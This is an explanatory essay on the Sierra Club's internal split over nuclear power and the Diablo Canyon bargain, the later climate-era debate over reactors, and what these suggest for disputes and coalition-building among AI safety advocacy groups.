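# The environmental movement's split over nuclear power and its lessons for AI safety coalitions

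## The two movements and what divides them

The environmental movement is a loose collection of organisations that campaign to protect nature and human health from pollution and overuse. Its members have disagreed about nuclear power since the 1960s. Many regard reactors as a danger to the people and land around them, while pro-nuclear environmentalists support the technology on environmental grounds, usually because it can replace coal and gas. The argument continues. World Nuclear News' *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026) reports that members of the Green Party of England and Wales voted in October 2026 to delete a promise to phase out nuclear power. Greens For Nuclear Energy, a pressure group that had campaigned for the change, called continued opposition "irrational for environmentalists" in *No compromise to combat climate change*. Andrew Stirling, a professor who has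 advised the British government on energy, called the motion "completely irrational" in a Guardian report republished as nuclear-news' *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026).

AI safety groups are mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. They are much younger than environmental groups, but some of their disputes look similar. They disagree about whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, and about what kind of law to ask for. They also disagree about working with AI-ethics critics, the researchers and advocates mainly concerned with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated power.

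### How a nuclear plant works, and why people fear it

A nuclear plant makes electricity from heat, as a coal plant does, but it gets the heat without burning anything. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes a uranium atom and splits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms in a chain reaction. The heat boils water, and the steam spins turbines that drive generators. Reactors have supplied about a fifth of American electricity since 1990, and they supplied about 68% of France's in 2021, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear power plants*. They emit no carbon dioxide while running, though mining uranium, making fuel and building the plant all take energy that may come from fossil fuels.

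The fears concern accidents, waste and weapons. An uncontrolled reaction could contaminate air and water over a wide area. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear power and the environment* rates this risk as small in the United States because of safety systems, operator training and regulation. Used fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the United States has no permanent site for it. Nuclear power can also help a country build weapons. Natural uranium is only 0.72% uranium-235, the form that splits easily, so most fuel makers enrich it, raising that share. Reactor fuel stays below 20% and weapon-grade uranium exceeds 90%, but the same machines can make both. Ferguson, in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs*, estimated that four or five more passes through an enrichment plant typically turn reactor fuel into weapon-grade uranium. Reactors also create plutonium,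 which a reprocessing plant can extract from used fuel and a government can put in a bomb. Bunn, a Harvard specialist on the subject, sees the main risk in enrichment and reprocessing, so a country that runs reactors on imported fuel and has neither kind of plant is a smaller worry.

### Environmental organisations

The Sierra Club, an American membership club, named all of these fears when its board voted in December 1974 to oppose new reactors until the problems of reactor safety, spent fuel and the diversion of material to weapons were solved and regulators could enforce the solutions. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the board also recommended closing existing reactors in phases. It readopted the 1974 position in May 2024, according to the Sierra Club's *Nuclear Power*. Membership clubs such as the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation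 get their influence from the size of their membership. The Sierra Club claimed 3.8 million members and supporters in 2021, when a pro-nuclear group was collecting signatures to change its position, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club* (2021).

Litigators work through courts and government agencies. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) employs lawyers and scientists to do this, and Earthjustice represents other groups in court. Direct-action groups, such as Greenpeace and the more extreme Earth First!, put pressure on companies from outside. Friends of the Earth, which a former head of the Sierra Club founded in 1969, shares their suspicion of business. A fourth type, which includes the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), The Nature Conservancy and Conservation International, negotiates with companies. In the best-known example, EDF worked with McDonald's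 on waste in 1990, and the chain replaced its polystyrene boxes with paper wraps.

Andrew Hoffman, a management scholar, measured how far these habits differ. For the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Shades of Green*, he looked for corporate partnerships or funding on the websites of the 69 American environmental groups with the largest budgets. He found none at 25 groups, and 869 ties to 664 companies at the other 44. Ties were common among groups that described their work as conservation (73%) and rare among those that worked on pollution control (18%), whose job is to challenge what companies do. In Hoffman's account, each tie gives a group influence over a company but makes it less independent of that company. The groups with ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, against $7.6 million for the rest. Critics of corporate partnership see that gap as a temptation, although large groups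 may simply attract more partners. The data date from the 2000s, and individual groups have moved since. The types also overlap. NRDC, a litigator, belonged to the U.S. Climate Action Partnership alongside BP and Ford.

A movement's radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, even when the two never meet. This is called the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a protest research group, described both directions in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Her example of a gain was Insulate Britain, whose unpopular road blockades drew attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. She also said that violence can taint a whole movement.

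### Groups on the AI side

No AI safety group resembles the Sierra Club. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most capable systems, is organised in more than 15 countries and put its total resources since 2023 at $600,000. Most of the field's money has gone elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $530 million to risks from advanced AI, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group and so has a stake in the claim, but Coefficient Giving's total is several hundred times PauseAI's.

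That group is Humans in Control, which began in January 2026 and wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Like PauseAI and Stop AI, it wants development stopped or paused, though the groups' demands differ in scope. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

Other groups seek laws that would require frontier companies, which build the most capable models, to test those models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the 2025 California law that requires such companies to publish their safety plans. These groups work patiently and often out of public view, and Transformer credits the insider approach with real but fragile results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

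Another group, whose position is the most disputed, works on the safety teams at the frontier companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. According to Justen, some in AI safety consider Anthropic hypocritical for speeding up a technology it calls dangerous. Others think that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, shame its rivals into better practice and warn governments when something goes wrong. Environmentalists had a similar dispute over EDF's work with McDonald's, although EDF did not make the products involved, whereas Anthropic builds AI itself.

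AI-ethics critics come from a different line of research, on unfairness in automated systems such as those used for facial recognition and prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, now leads the Distributed AI Research Institute. The AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League are other established centres. A newer British group, Pull The Plug, campaigns on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, and called a march through London for 5 December 2026.

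The divisions have become less clear since 2023. AI safety groups have taken up job losses and concentrated corporate power, and climate groups have taken up AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and two environmental organisations, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, among the partners in the walkout on 20 October 2026.

### Three pairings

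Open-weight models are the AI counterpart to nuclear power. An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A company can keep that file on its own computers and let people use the model through an app, which allows the company to watch for abuse and withdraw the service. If it publishes the file instead, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Supporters say this spreads power beyond a handful of companies and lets outside researchers examine the model. Critics answer that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the file once others have copied it. Open access to the file creates both the benefits and the dangers, just as the same enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs.

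In both disputes, some members of a movement see a remedy where others see a danger, but opponents of nuclear power also deny that the remedy works. The 39 campaigners and scientists who protested against the Green Party's vote called nuclear power "too slow, too hazardous, and too costly", as quoted in nuclear-news' *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn* (2026). A hundred groups made a similar case at the UN climate conference that November, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026). So the two sides disagree about the facts as well as how to weigh them. It matters whether people also disagree about the facts of open-weight models, the subject of open letters in July 2026, because evidence can settle some disputes about facts but rarely settles disputes about values.

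A campaign's effect also depends heavily on substitution, meaning what people build or use instead of the thing it stops. A wind farm or a coal plant may replace a cancelled reactor. If one company keeps its weights closed, users may turn to a rival's open model. Judging a campaign therefore requires estimating what would have happened if the group had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

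Carbon markets are the environmental counterpart to AI regulation. In a carbon market, a government caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lowers the cap over time to reduce the total. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that cannot. Large emitters have reason to help design such a system, so a group that supports it gains partners whom other environmentalists regard as the problem. AI bills can divide groups in a similar way. A group that asks for a disclosure law may find a frontier company willing to discuss the wording, while one that asks for a pause probably will not.

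Preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, could force AI safety groups to choose between allies. A national safety law that also preempted state laws might win over AI companies but lose the support of the people who wrote the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to penalise states that regulate AI, after the Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had opposed it. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

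Like environmentalists, AI safety campaigners must decide whom to oppose, and their choice affects whether they ally with AI-ethics critics. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust industry, and that it is a mistake to sort AI companies into good and bad. Campaigners who agree will find AI-ethics critics natural allies and safety staff at Anthropic awkward ones, while those who think a careful company is the best hope will tend to prefer the safety staff.

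Groups can share an opponent while agreeing on little else. A coalition consists of groups that keep separate aims but act together on a shared demand. It often rests on an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a specific action but disagree about the reasons for it. The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which are unlikely to agree on why AI is dangerous. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations, wants AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", though AI safety groups disagree about openness.

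### What the comparison can and cannot show

Activists already draw different lessons from history. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel wrote in 2023 that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". De Simone admires the climate movement's distrust of industry but doesn't want AI safety to divide the American parties as climate has. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But as Transformer points out, that campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery, which is too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. Because activists can choose both the precedent and the lesson, they can find historical support for almost any strategy.

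Comparing the two movements can suggest mechanisms to look for, but it can't support a forecast. If carbon markets divided environmental groups by determining which companies could be partners, researchers can check whether AI bills divide AI safety groups in the same way, though they may not. Two movements are a tiny sample, and their differences may matter more than their similarities, starting with how fast the technology changes. People in the AI safety movement have also read about the environmental movement, and some are trying to prevent a similar split.

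## How a bargain over Diablo Canyon split the Sierra Club

Many American conservationists in the 1950s liked nuclear power because it could replace the dams they feared. David Brower, who became the Sierra Club's executive director in 1952, argued that reactors could replace a dam proposed for Dinosaur National Monument, and the club won that fight. By 1969 he was turning against reactors, had fallen out with his oldest friends over the Diablo Canyon plant, and had resigned. The historian Susan Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, traced the quarrel through the club's minutes, private letters and interviews with people on both sides.

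### Bodega Bay

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), then the country's largest utility, began acquiring land in 1958 on Bodega Head, a peninsula fifty miles north of San Francisco. In 1961 it confirmed that it would build a reactor there. The Sierra Club wanted the state to make the headland a park, and its directors objected to the loss of scenery, but they would not question the reactor's safety. Wellock (1992), in *Battle for Bodega Bay*, describes a leadership of doctors, professors and lawyers who trusted government experts, preferred to deal with senior people in industry, and worried about the club's tax exemption. Harold Bradley, a former president, also worried that it would be awkward to call reactors dangerous, because the club had recommended them as a substitute for dams and would probably need to do so again.

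David Pesonen, a young editor on the club's staff, believed arguments about scenery alone would never stop PG&E. When the club's leaders rejected his plan to campaign on safety, he quit and took over a struggling local group, the Northern California Association to Preserve Bodega Head and Harbor. It had nearly 2,000 members by the end of 1963, and its organisers ranged from libertarians to former members of a radical labour union. Doris Sloan, who led the campaign in the surrounding county, had joined because officials ignored local people, but recalled that most residents cared about safety. Local creameries, which had read about contaminated milk after a reactor accident in England, agreed to pay the group's legal bills.

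In August 1963 a geologist Pesonen had hired found an earthquake fault running through PG&E's excavation. The US Geological Survey then judged the site unsuitable, and the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, advised against construction. PG&E gave up in October 1964. Its executives later put the loss at $4 million.

The club had not led this campaign, but it gained from it. In Wellock's account, PG&E was reluctant to fight conservationists again, so it sought talks with the club about its next coastal reactor. That looks like a radical flank effect that helped the moderates, although the fault may have done as much as the protesters to stop the plant. The episode also left the club's board divided about nuclear safety and without an agreed policy on it.

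### Nipomo Dunes for Diablo Canyon

PG&E turned next to Nipomo Dunes, an area with rare plants in San Luis Obispo County, where it bought 1,121 acres. The county was poor, and its officials had zoned the dunes for heavy industry. The Sierra Club had recommended making them a state park. This time the company approached Conservation Associates, a small San Francisco group that raised money for parks and favored nuclear technology. One of its three founders, Doris Leonard, was married to Richard Leonard, a long-serving Sierra Club director. The group introduced PG&E's executives to William Siri, the club's new president.

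Siri was a biophysicist who studied radiation, and he considered nuclear power safe and necessary. High Country News quotes him calling it "one of the chief long-term hopes for conservation", because it would keep coal plants and dams out of wild country. He and Conservation Associates told PG&E that a plant at Nipomo would have to stand about a mile back from the water. Carrying cooling water that far through the dunes would have been very expensive, so the company agreed to look elsewhere. It eventually settled on Diablo Canyon, part of a cattle ranch farther up the coast. Siri and his allies then reached a verbal agreement with PG&E's chairman and president. The company would try to acquire the canyon and free the dunes for a park if the club committed itself to Diablo as a reactor site.

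The full board first heard of the talks on 7 May 1966. Siri and Kathy Jackson, a club leader from the county, called the canyon a "treeless slot" and said that no other bargain could save the dunes. Frederick Eissler, a Santa Barbara teacher who had joined the board in 1963 and corresponded with critics of reactor safety, protested that the club would be approving a dangerous machine. He added that the club had regretted recommending sites for development before. Brower asked only for more time, since PG&E's deadline was the end of the month. The board approved the bargain by nine votes to one, with two abstentions, on condition that the plant not harm marine life, that power lines avoid a nearby canyon, and that air pollution and radiation stay within licensed limits. PG&E announced the site three days later.

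Hardly anyone at the meeting knew the site. Jackson had walked briefly along the shore at the canyon's mouth, and Siri had flown over that part of the coast. The following February, the club's magazine, the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967), reported that only two directors had seen the site at the time of the meeting. Schrepfer thinks Martin Litton was probably the only one, and he missed the meeting. Members had little chance to object. In its summer issue, the Sierra Club Bulletin (1966) gave the bargain one sentence, after an item on student dues, and did not mention that the power plant would be nuclear.

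### A dispute about a reactor becomes a dispute about authority

Litton, the travel editor of *Sunset* magazine, wrote to PG&E's president that supporters of the bargain had "fraudulently obtained" the vote. Litton's photographs showed huge live oaks, crowded tide pools and a shore with no road or railway, and Jackson told him they were "a complete revelation". Eissler was at least as concerned about radiation as about the landscape. When he asked Siri to send members an article on contamination from reactors, Siri refused, saying that few of them knew enough science to judge it. Litton and Eissler together won over Brower. Litton showed him the pictures, and Eissler asked whether he knew why PG&E wanted such a remote site and whether he had seen the evacuation plans.

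Brower soon widened the argument. At a board meeting in September 1966, he said that more electricity would encourage more industry and population growth, which would destroy the environment. Siri answered that demand for power had followed the forecasts for decades and that only a worldwide disaster would change that trend. Brower's objection would have applied equally to a coal plant, so the dispute was no longer only about the canyon or reactors. The board declined to include Diablo in a proposed moratorium on new coastal plants, by eight votes to three according to the Bulletin.

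At the same meeting the directors tightened their control over Brower's spending, although the club's finances were still reasonably sound. Schrepfer attributes the tighter control partly to Brower's position on Diablo, which had made the board less tolerant of his habit of acting without its full approval. For many people in the club, the main question was now whether an employee could campaign against a decision of the elected board.

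Several of those who upheld the bargain did not much like it. George Marshall, who succeeded Siri as president, said he would have fought for the canyon if he had seen a reasonable chance of saving it. Michael McCloskey, the conservation director, was uncomfortable that Siri had negotiated behind closed doors, but thought members should not second-guess a leader who had made a commitment in good faith. Alex Hildebrand, a former director, thought it was wrong to go back on the agreement "whether it was right or wrong". In January 1967 Brower issued a press release calling the club's endorsement of Diablo provisional. Marshall reprimanded him, writing that staff had to follow board policy and could not lead efforts to reverse it. Brower replied that directors in the minority had asked for the release and that members had a right to petition. Siri later recalled that by then people found it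 "almost impossible psychologically" to change their position.

### The referendum of 1967

A petition with just over fifty signatures forced the first referendum on a board decision in the club's 75-year history. The petitioners drafted two statements for members to choose between, one asking the club to urge that the Diablo region remain unaltered until planners had surveyed the coast, and the other favouring construction there. The board ruled that these were not parallel and substituted a yes-or-no question on its own policy, which opened by calling for the preservation of Nipomo Dunes and then accepted Diablo as the alternative. Members who wanted to protect both places therefore had to vote against a text that called for preserving the dunes.

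The February Bulletin printed a statement from each side. Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams, also a director, wrote that electricity use was doubling every decade. They argued against building plants inland because cooling one of Diablo's size there would evaporate more than 180,000 acre-feet of water a year, and California would have to build more dams to supply it. They also asked members to protect the club's "respect and integrity". Nine opponents, including Brower, Eissler, Litton and Pesonen, replied that PG&E had made no binding promise to spare the dunes and that other companies also threatened them. They wrote that choosing sites for industry was not the club's job and that trading one place for another was "very apt to be divisive".

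Before the referendum, a committee the board had appointed reported that two other coastal sites, Moss Landing and Morro Bay, were acceptable on both cost and scenery. Both already had conventional power stations. The report weakened Siri's claim that the choice was between the dunes and the canyon, but at his suggestion the board took no action on it until after the vote.

The two sides fundamentally disagreed about whether a campaigning group should bargain at all. An editorial about dams in the Grand Canyon, in the March issue of the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967), held that advocates should state their convictions and leave compromise to policymakers, and that a group that compromised at the start would probably end up with a result between weak and bad. Siri and Adams agreed about the Grand Canyon. Elsewhere, they argued, the club could not halt coastal development for the next five to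 ten years and could save more through separate agreements than through a string of lost battles. Their approach relied on PG&E to keep an unwritten promise, while their opponents assumed the club was strong enough to save both places, which nobody could know without risking the dunes.

Members upheld the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. High Country News reports that they "sided with Siri and nuclear power". Schrepfer thinks members were probably less concerned with nuclear power or the site than with protecting the club's integrity and credibility, at a time when protesters across the country were challenging authority. The campaign material supports her. Neither statement in the Bulletin discussed whether reactors were safe, and the club's council, which represented its chapters, had asked members to vote for the "integrity of the Sierra Club".

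Other results from the same ballot fit her reading less well. Members re-elected Litton, who had accused his colleagues of deceiving the board. A majority also voted, by 9,059 to 6,994, to give the executive director a seat on the board, but this fell short of the two-thirds needed. Members determined to defend the board against its critics would hardly have done both. There is also little sign that they opposed reactors. Wellock finds that members were generally unconcerned about safety and even favoured building nuclear plants in developed areas to spare the wilderness. At most, the Diablo Canyon vote shows that they did not object to nuclear power enough to break an agreement over it.

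### The dissenters win the board and lose the members

Ten former leaders read the result as a mandate to remove Brower from control of the magazine, press relations, policy and money. Letters defending him arrived from across the country, and the board kept him on. In April 1968, four candidates from a pro-Brower slate won board seats, which gave opponents of the Diablo plant a majority. Eight directors wrote to PG&E that June, asking it to stop the bulldozers and investigate other sites. In September the board called the original bargain "a mistake of principle and policy", but directors disagreed about whether this changed the club's position. The board settled the dispute in December by resolving to oppose the plant, and asked members to endorse the decision.

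By then the state's utilities commission had approved the plant, and defenders of the bargain considered the reversal a breach of faith. Richard Leonard told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that PG&E did not deserve to be "double-crossed". He and Adams had also joined another member, Richard Sill, in accusing Brower of insubordination and financial irresponsibility. Brower denied the charges, but the club was running a deficit, and he had angered his critics by placing an expensive advertisement in *The New York Times*. Brower took leave to run for the board.

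In April 1969 members rejected the new policy on Diablo by 30,579 votes to 10,346, or about three to one. Brower and everyone else on his slate lost. Schrepfer gives the same margin for the slate, but the totals in the May issue of the Sierra Club Bulletin (1969) show a closer race. Brower received 16,253 votes, and the winning candidate with the fewest votes received 22,404. On those figures, at least 5,900 people voted for Brower but not for his position on Diablo. Opponents' share of the vote on the plant also fell, from just under a third in 1967 to a quarter, even though more than twice as many members voted. Both facts support Schrepfer's explanation that members resented the board for reversing their earlier decision.

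Brower resigned in early May. He told the board that he would not set up a splinter organisation, as many people had urged, because he disliked "dividing what should be unified". He would instead form a new group to add to the work of existing ones. According to EBSCO's *Brower Forms Friends of the Earth*, he and three friends incorporated Friends of the Earth in New York that month, along with the League of Conservation Voters. That account traces his distrust of compromise to Glen Canyon in Utah, where the government built a dam that he later regretted not fighting at a critical moment.

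Friends of the Earth made opposition to economic growth central to its programme and worked internationally from the start. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for a moratorium on nuclear power and the closure of all reactors until someone could prove them safe and find a way to isolate their waste. The Sierra Club had never taken a similar position.

### The club votes against new reactors

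For several years after Brower left, the club largely followed Siri on nuclear power. In 1972 its directors voted twice not to oppose the technology. They also declined to support a California ballot measure for a five-year moratorium on new plants, although Brower, still a member, asked them to at a board meeting. Siri expected a meltdown somewhere within about twenty-five years, but he compared it to a dam failure, a disaster that society survives and learns to accept.

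The Atomic Energy Commission's hearings in 1972 and 1973 did more to change the board's mind. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs constant cooling. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel overheats and releases radioactive material. The hearings revealed that the commission's assurances about this system were based on computer models that nobody had tested in an operating plant. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth took part as members of a coalition of sixty environmental groups that got its technical advice from the Union of Concerned Scientists. A Bulletin article warned that if the system failed, an accident could kill or injure people as far as 100 miles away.

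In November 1973 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the US Geological Survey had located a major fault about two and a half miles offshore from the Diablo Canyon reactors. The designers had thought the nearest one was twenty miles away. They had built the plant to withstand ground acceleration of 0.4 g (0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity), but the estimated peak for the new fault, later named the Hosgri Fault, was 1.15 g. Friends of the Earth alleged that two oil geologists had mapped ninety miles of the fault by 1969 and that PG&E's head geologist knew of it by 1971. A fault had stopped the Bodega project when it was little more than a hole in the ground, but at Diablo Canyon PG&E had already spent $650 million and had the first reactor three-quarters complete, so it modified the plant and continued.

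The club's energy committee, on which Siri served, still advised against supporting a moratorium. Brower again spoke in favor of one, and the board adopted its 1974 policy against new reactors. Schrepfer, citing the minutes, dates the vote to January, while the Sierra Club dates it to December. Besides the conditions on safety, waste and weapons, the version she quotes required policies to deal with excessive energy use and "unnecessary economic growth". Brower had told the board something similar in 1966. The current policy, amended in 2016, no longer mentions growth.

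Even then the club kept Siri's bargain. The 1974 resolution exempted plants that were operating or under construction, and the club withdrew its support for Diablo only in May 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. That spring the Bulletin reported a survey in which members agreed with the 1974 policy by 69% to 27%.

### What the club lost and gained

Edgar Wayburn, the club's president, described the damage in the April issue of the Sierra Club Bulletin (1969), before he knew the election result. The campaign, which he called "civil war", had used up tens of thousands of dollars and a great deal of volunteers' time, put off major donors and weakened the club's public image. Book sales had added to the club's money troubles by failing to bring in the expected profits. Membership rose from 50,543 in May 1967 to more than 77,500 in May 1969, so any members the dispute drove away were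 too few to show in the totals. But the club lost Brower, whose books and newspaper advertisements had done much to make it famous, and the dispute ended his friendships with Leonard and Adams, which went back to the 1930s.

The Sierra Club also lost its willingness to make such bargains. Siri's side won both membership votes, and the state eventually acquired the dunes for a park, so he got what he wanted from the deal. Yet Schrepfer finds that the club refused to help PG&E choose sites again and did not build on the precedent. Siri had hoped to show that conservationists could save more by negotiating with industry, but the damage this agreement did to the club probably discouraged anyone from trying another.

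The benefits of having a second, bolder organisation are harder to establish. Friends of the Earth could support tactics that the club would not use. It endorsed the Abalone Alliance, a network of protesters who blockaded Diablo in September 1981, when police made about 1,900 arrests. The club kept to lobbying, lawsuits and ballot campaigns. People who disagreed about methods could now support different groups instead of fighting for control of the same board. Schrepfer concludes that the two organisations ended up as allies.

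It is doubtful that Friends of the Earth also pulled the club towards its 1974 decision. Brower put much the same case to the board in 1972 and 1974, and it failed the first time. In between, the hearings continued and the Hosgri Fault came to light, which suggests that new evidence mattered more than pressure from a rival. Wellock describes the outcome as a long-term ideological victory for the radicals, and on policy it was. But Litton was still on the board in 1972, making the same arguments from inside, so the radicals might have won without a separate organisation. Bodega Bay is better evidence that outsiders can help a moderate group, because PG&E changed its behaviour towards the club after Pesonen's campaign there.

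Neither organisation stopped the Diablo Canyon plant. Its first reactor began commercial operation in May 1985, and environmentalists later disagreed again over whether to close it.

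## How climate change reopened the argument over nuclear power

In the 1960s William Siri defended reactors as the alternative to dams and coal plants, and David Brower replied that more electricity would only bring more growth. Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, developed Brower's argument into an energy policy. In *Energy Strategy*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Lovins (1976) contrasted two paths. On the "hard path", which the American government was following, the country would build ever more coal plants and reactors and run more of its economy on electricity. On the "soft path" it would waste less energy and gradually move to solar, wind and other renewables, using fossil fuels more cleanly in the meantime.

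Lovins started from what people want energy for, mostly heat and movement. He calculated that only about 8% of American energy use needed electricity. A steam-driven power plant loses roughly two-thirds of its heat in generating electricity, so heating a house with that electricity wastes most of the fuel. Insulation and a rooftop solar collector could keep the house warm instead. He also cited climate change against the hard path, because burning so much coal would probably double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. His objection was partly political, as he disliked a system in which households depended on a remote technical elite.

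Lovins considered the two paths mutually exclusive, so he saw reactors as an obstacle to the soft path as well as a danger. Many engineers disagreed. *Soft vs hard energy paths*, a collection of ten critical essays, includes one called "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So". According to RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, the United States in 2012 was using half the energy it would have needed at 1975 levels of efficiency, close to his soft-path graph. But the country still relied on fossil fuels. Lovins was largely right about demand but much less accurate about how quickly renewables would take over the supply.

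### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Before the accident about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards each side had about 45%. Support recovered a little within months and then fell again, partly because a public report on the accident led to another round of news coverage.

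By most estimates, the Three Mile Island accident did little physical harm. Earlier American reactor accidents, some fatal, had attracted much less attention. This one came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it. The accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week. A spokesman for the plant's owner ruled out the risk of a meltdown, but federal regulators soon contradicted him. In a *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, although reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a bomb.

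In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across much of Europe. The strength of the public reaction varied widely between countries and did not match how badly the fallout had affected each one. Press coverage and trust in the authorities seem to have influenced opinion at least as much as the measured damage. The fear could still be reasonable, since people who cannot judge a reactor for themselves have to judge those who run it. But Chernobyl does not explain why environmental groups first opposed nuclear power, since the Sierra Club had adopted its policy against new reactors in 1974.

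### Climate scientists write to the opponents

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. The coal and gas plants that reactors might replace now looked far more dangerous, and some environmentalists concluded that the movement should have opposed fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Groups such as the Breakthrough Institute (a research organisation), Generation Atomic and Mothers for Nuclear have since campaigned for reactors on climate grounds. High Country News gives their motto as "Split, don't emit" and notes that their position closely resembles Siri's.

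On 3 November 2013, Hansen, who had been promoting nuclear power for several years, published an open letter with three other climate and energy scientists, Ken Caldeira, Kerry Emanuel and Tom Wigley. They addressed it to people "influencing environmental policy but opposed to nuclear power". According to extracts in the Breakthrough Institute's *Top Climate Scientists Urge Support of Nuclear Power*, they wrote that renewables could not grow fast enough to supply the world with cheap, reliable power. They conceded that the climate might in theory be stabilised without nuclear power, but saw "no credible path" to doing so in practice. They repeated the appeal at the 2015 Paris climate talks, where Hansen called it crazy not to use every tool, as quoted in Scientific American's *Nuclear Power Must Make a Comeback for Climate's Sake*.

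In January 2014, 311 organisations signed a reply drafted by the Civil Society Institute and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group. Most were small, though Grist's *Enviros and climate scientists continue their fight over nuclear power* lists Greenpeace USA and the Environmental Working Group among the critics who joined. Michael Mariotte explained their reasons in NIRS's *The grassroots response to Dr. James Hansen's call for more nukes*. He agreed completely with Hansen about the danger of climate change and called him "a real expert" on that subject, but not on energy.

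### Premises and replies

Barrett (2014) reports in *Is Nuclear Power the Answer to Climate Change?* that Hansen and his colleagues expected new plants to be much safer because of passive safety systems, which use natural forces such as gravity to cool a reactor when its pumps fail. Opponents pointed to Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of several Japanese reactors in 2011. One opponent told Voice of America that no country was more technologically advanced than Japan. How often reactors fail and how many people they harm are factual questions, though serious accidents are too rare to provide much data. Whether a small chance of contaminating a whole region is worse than the steady harm from burning coal is a question of values. Siri, who compared a meltdown to a dam failure, could have accepted his opponents' estimate of the odds of an accident and still disagreed with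 them.

The scientists hoped that new reactors would burn existing used fuel. Mariotte answered that those designs would need an expensive reprocessing industry, which he considered dirtier and more dangerous than the reactors, and that reprocessing would not reduce the volume of high-level waste. Chemists and engineers can settle the question of volume, but not how much danger people today may leave to those who live thousands of years from now. Opinion on waste can also change without new evidence, as it did in California. In the 1970s the state's lawmakers banned new reactors until the federal government found a permanent site for used fuel. There is still no site, yet Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers now worry much less about storage than about meeting the state's 2045 target for clean electricity. In August 2026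 they passed a bill to commission a study on partly lifting the ban.

The scientists also thought that modern technology could reduce the risk of weapons proliferation. Lovins had taken the opposite view in 1976, when he proposed that the United States abandon nuclear power partly to discourage its spread abroad. The risk depends heavily on the country. Running Diablo Canyon for a few more years would hardly add to it, because the United States already has nuclear weapons and the plant does not reprocess its fuel. This disagreement is mostly factual, although people who agree about the risk may differ over how much of it to accept in exchange for lower emissions.

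Mariotte's case on cost has held up well for new American plants. He wrote that companies could not build reactors without government support or money collected from customers in advance, and that most of the roughly thirty reactors proposed between 2008 and 2010 were making no progress. Five were under construction when the scientists published their letter. Utilities abandoned the two in South Carolina after billions of dollars in overruns. Friends of the Earth's *Ending Dangerous Nuclear Power* credits the group with the leading role in that decision, but also mentions the overruns, cheap renewables and flat demand, any of which might have been enough to end the project. The two in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Hansen and his colleagues had expected innovation and economies of scale to bring costs down.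 Costs could still fall if a company built many copies of one design, which nobody in the United States has done recently.

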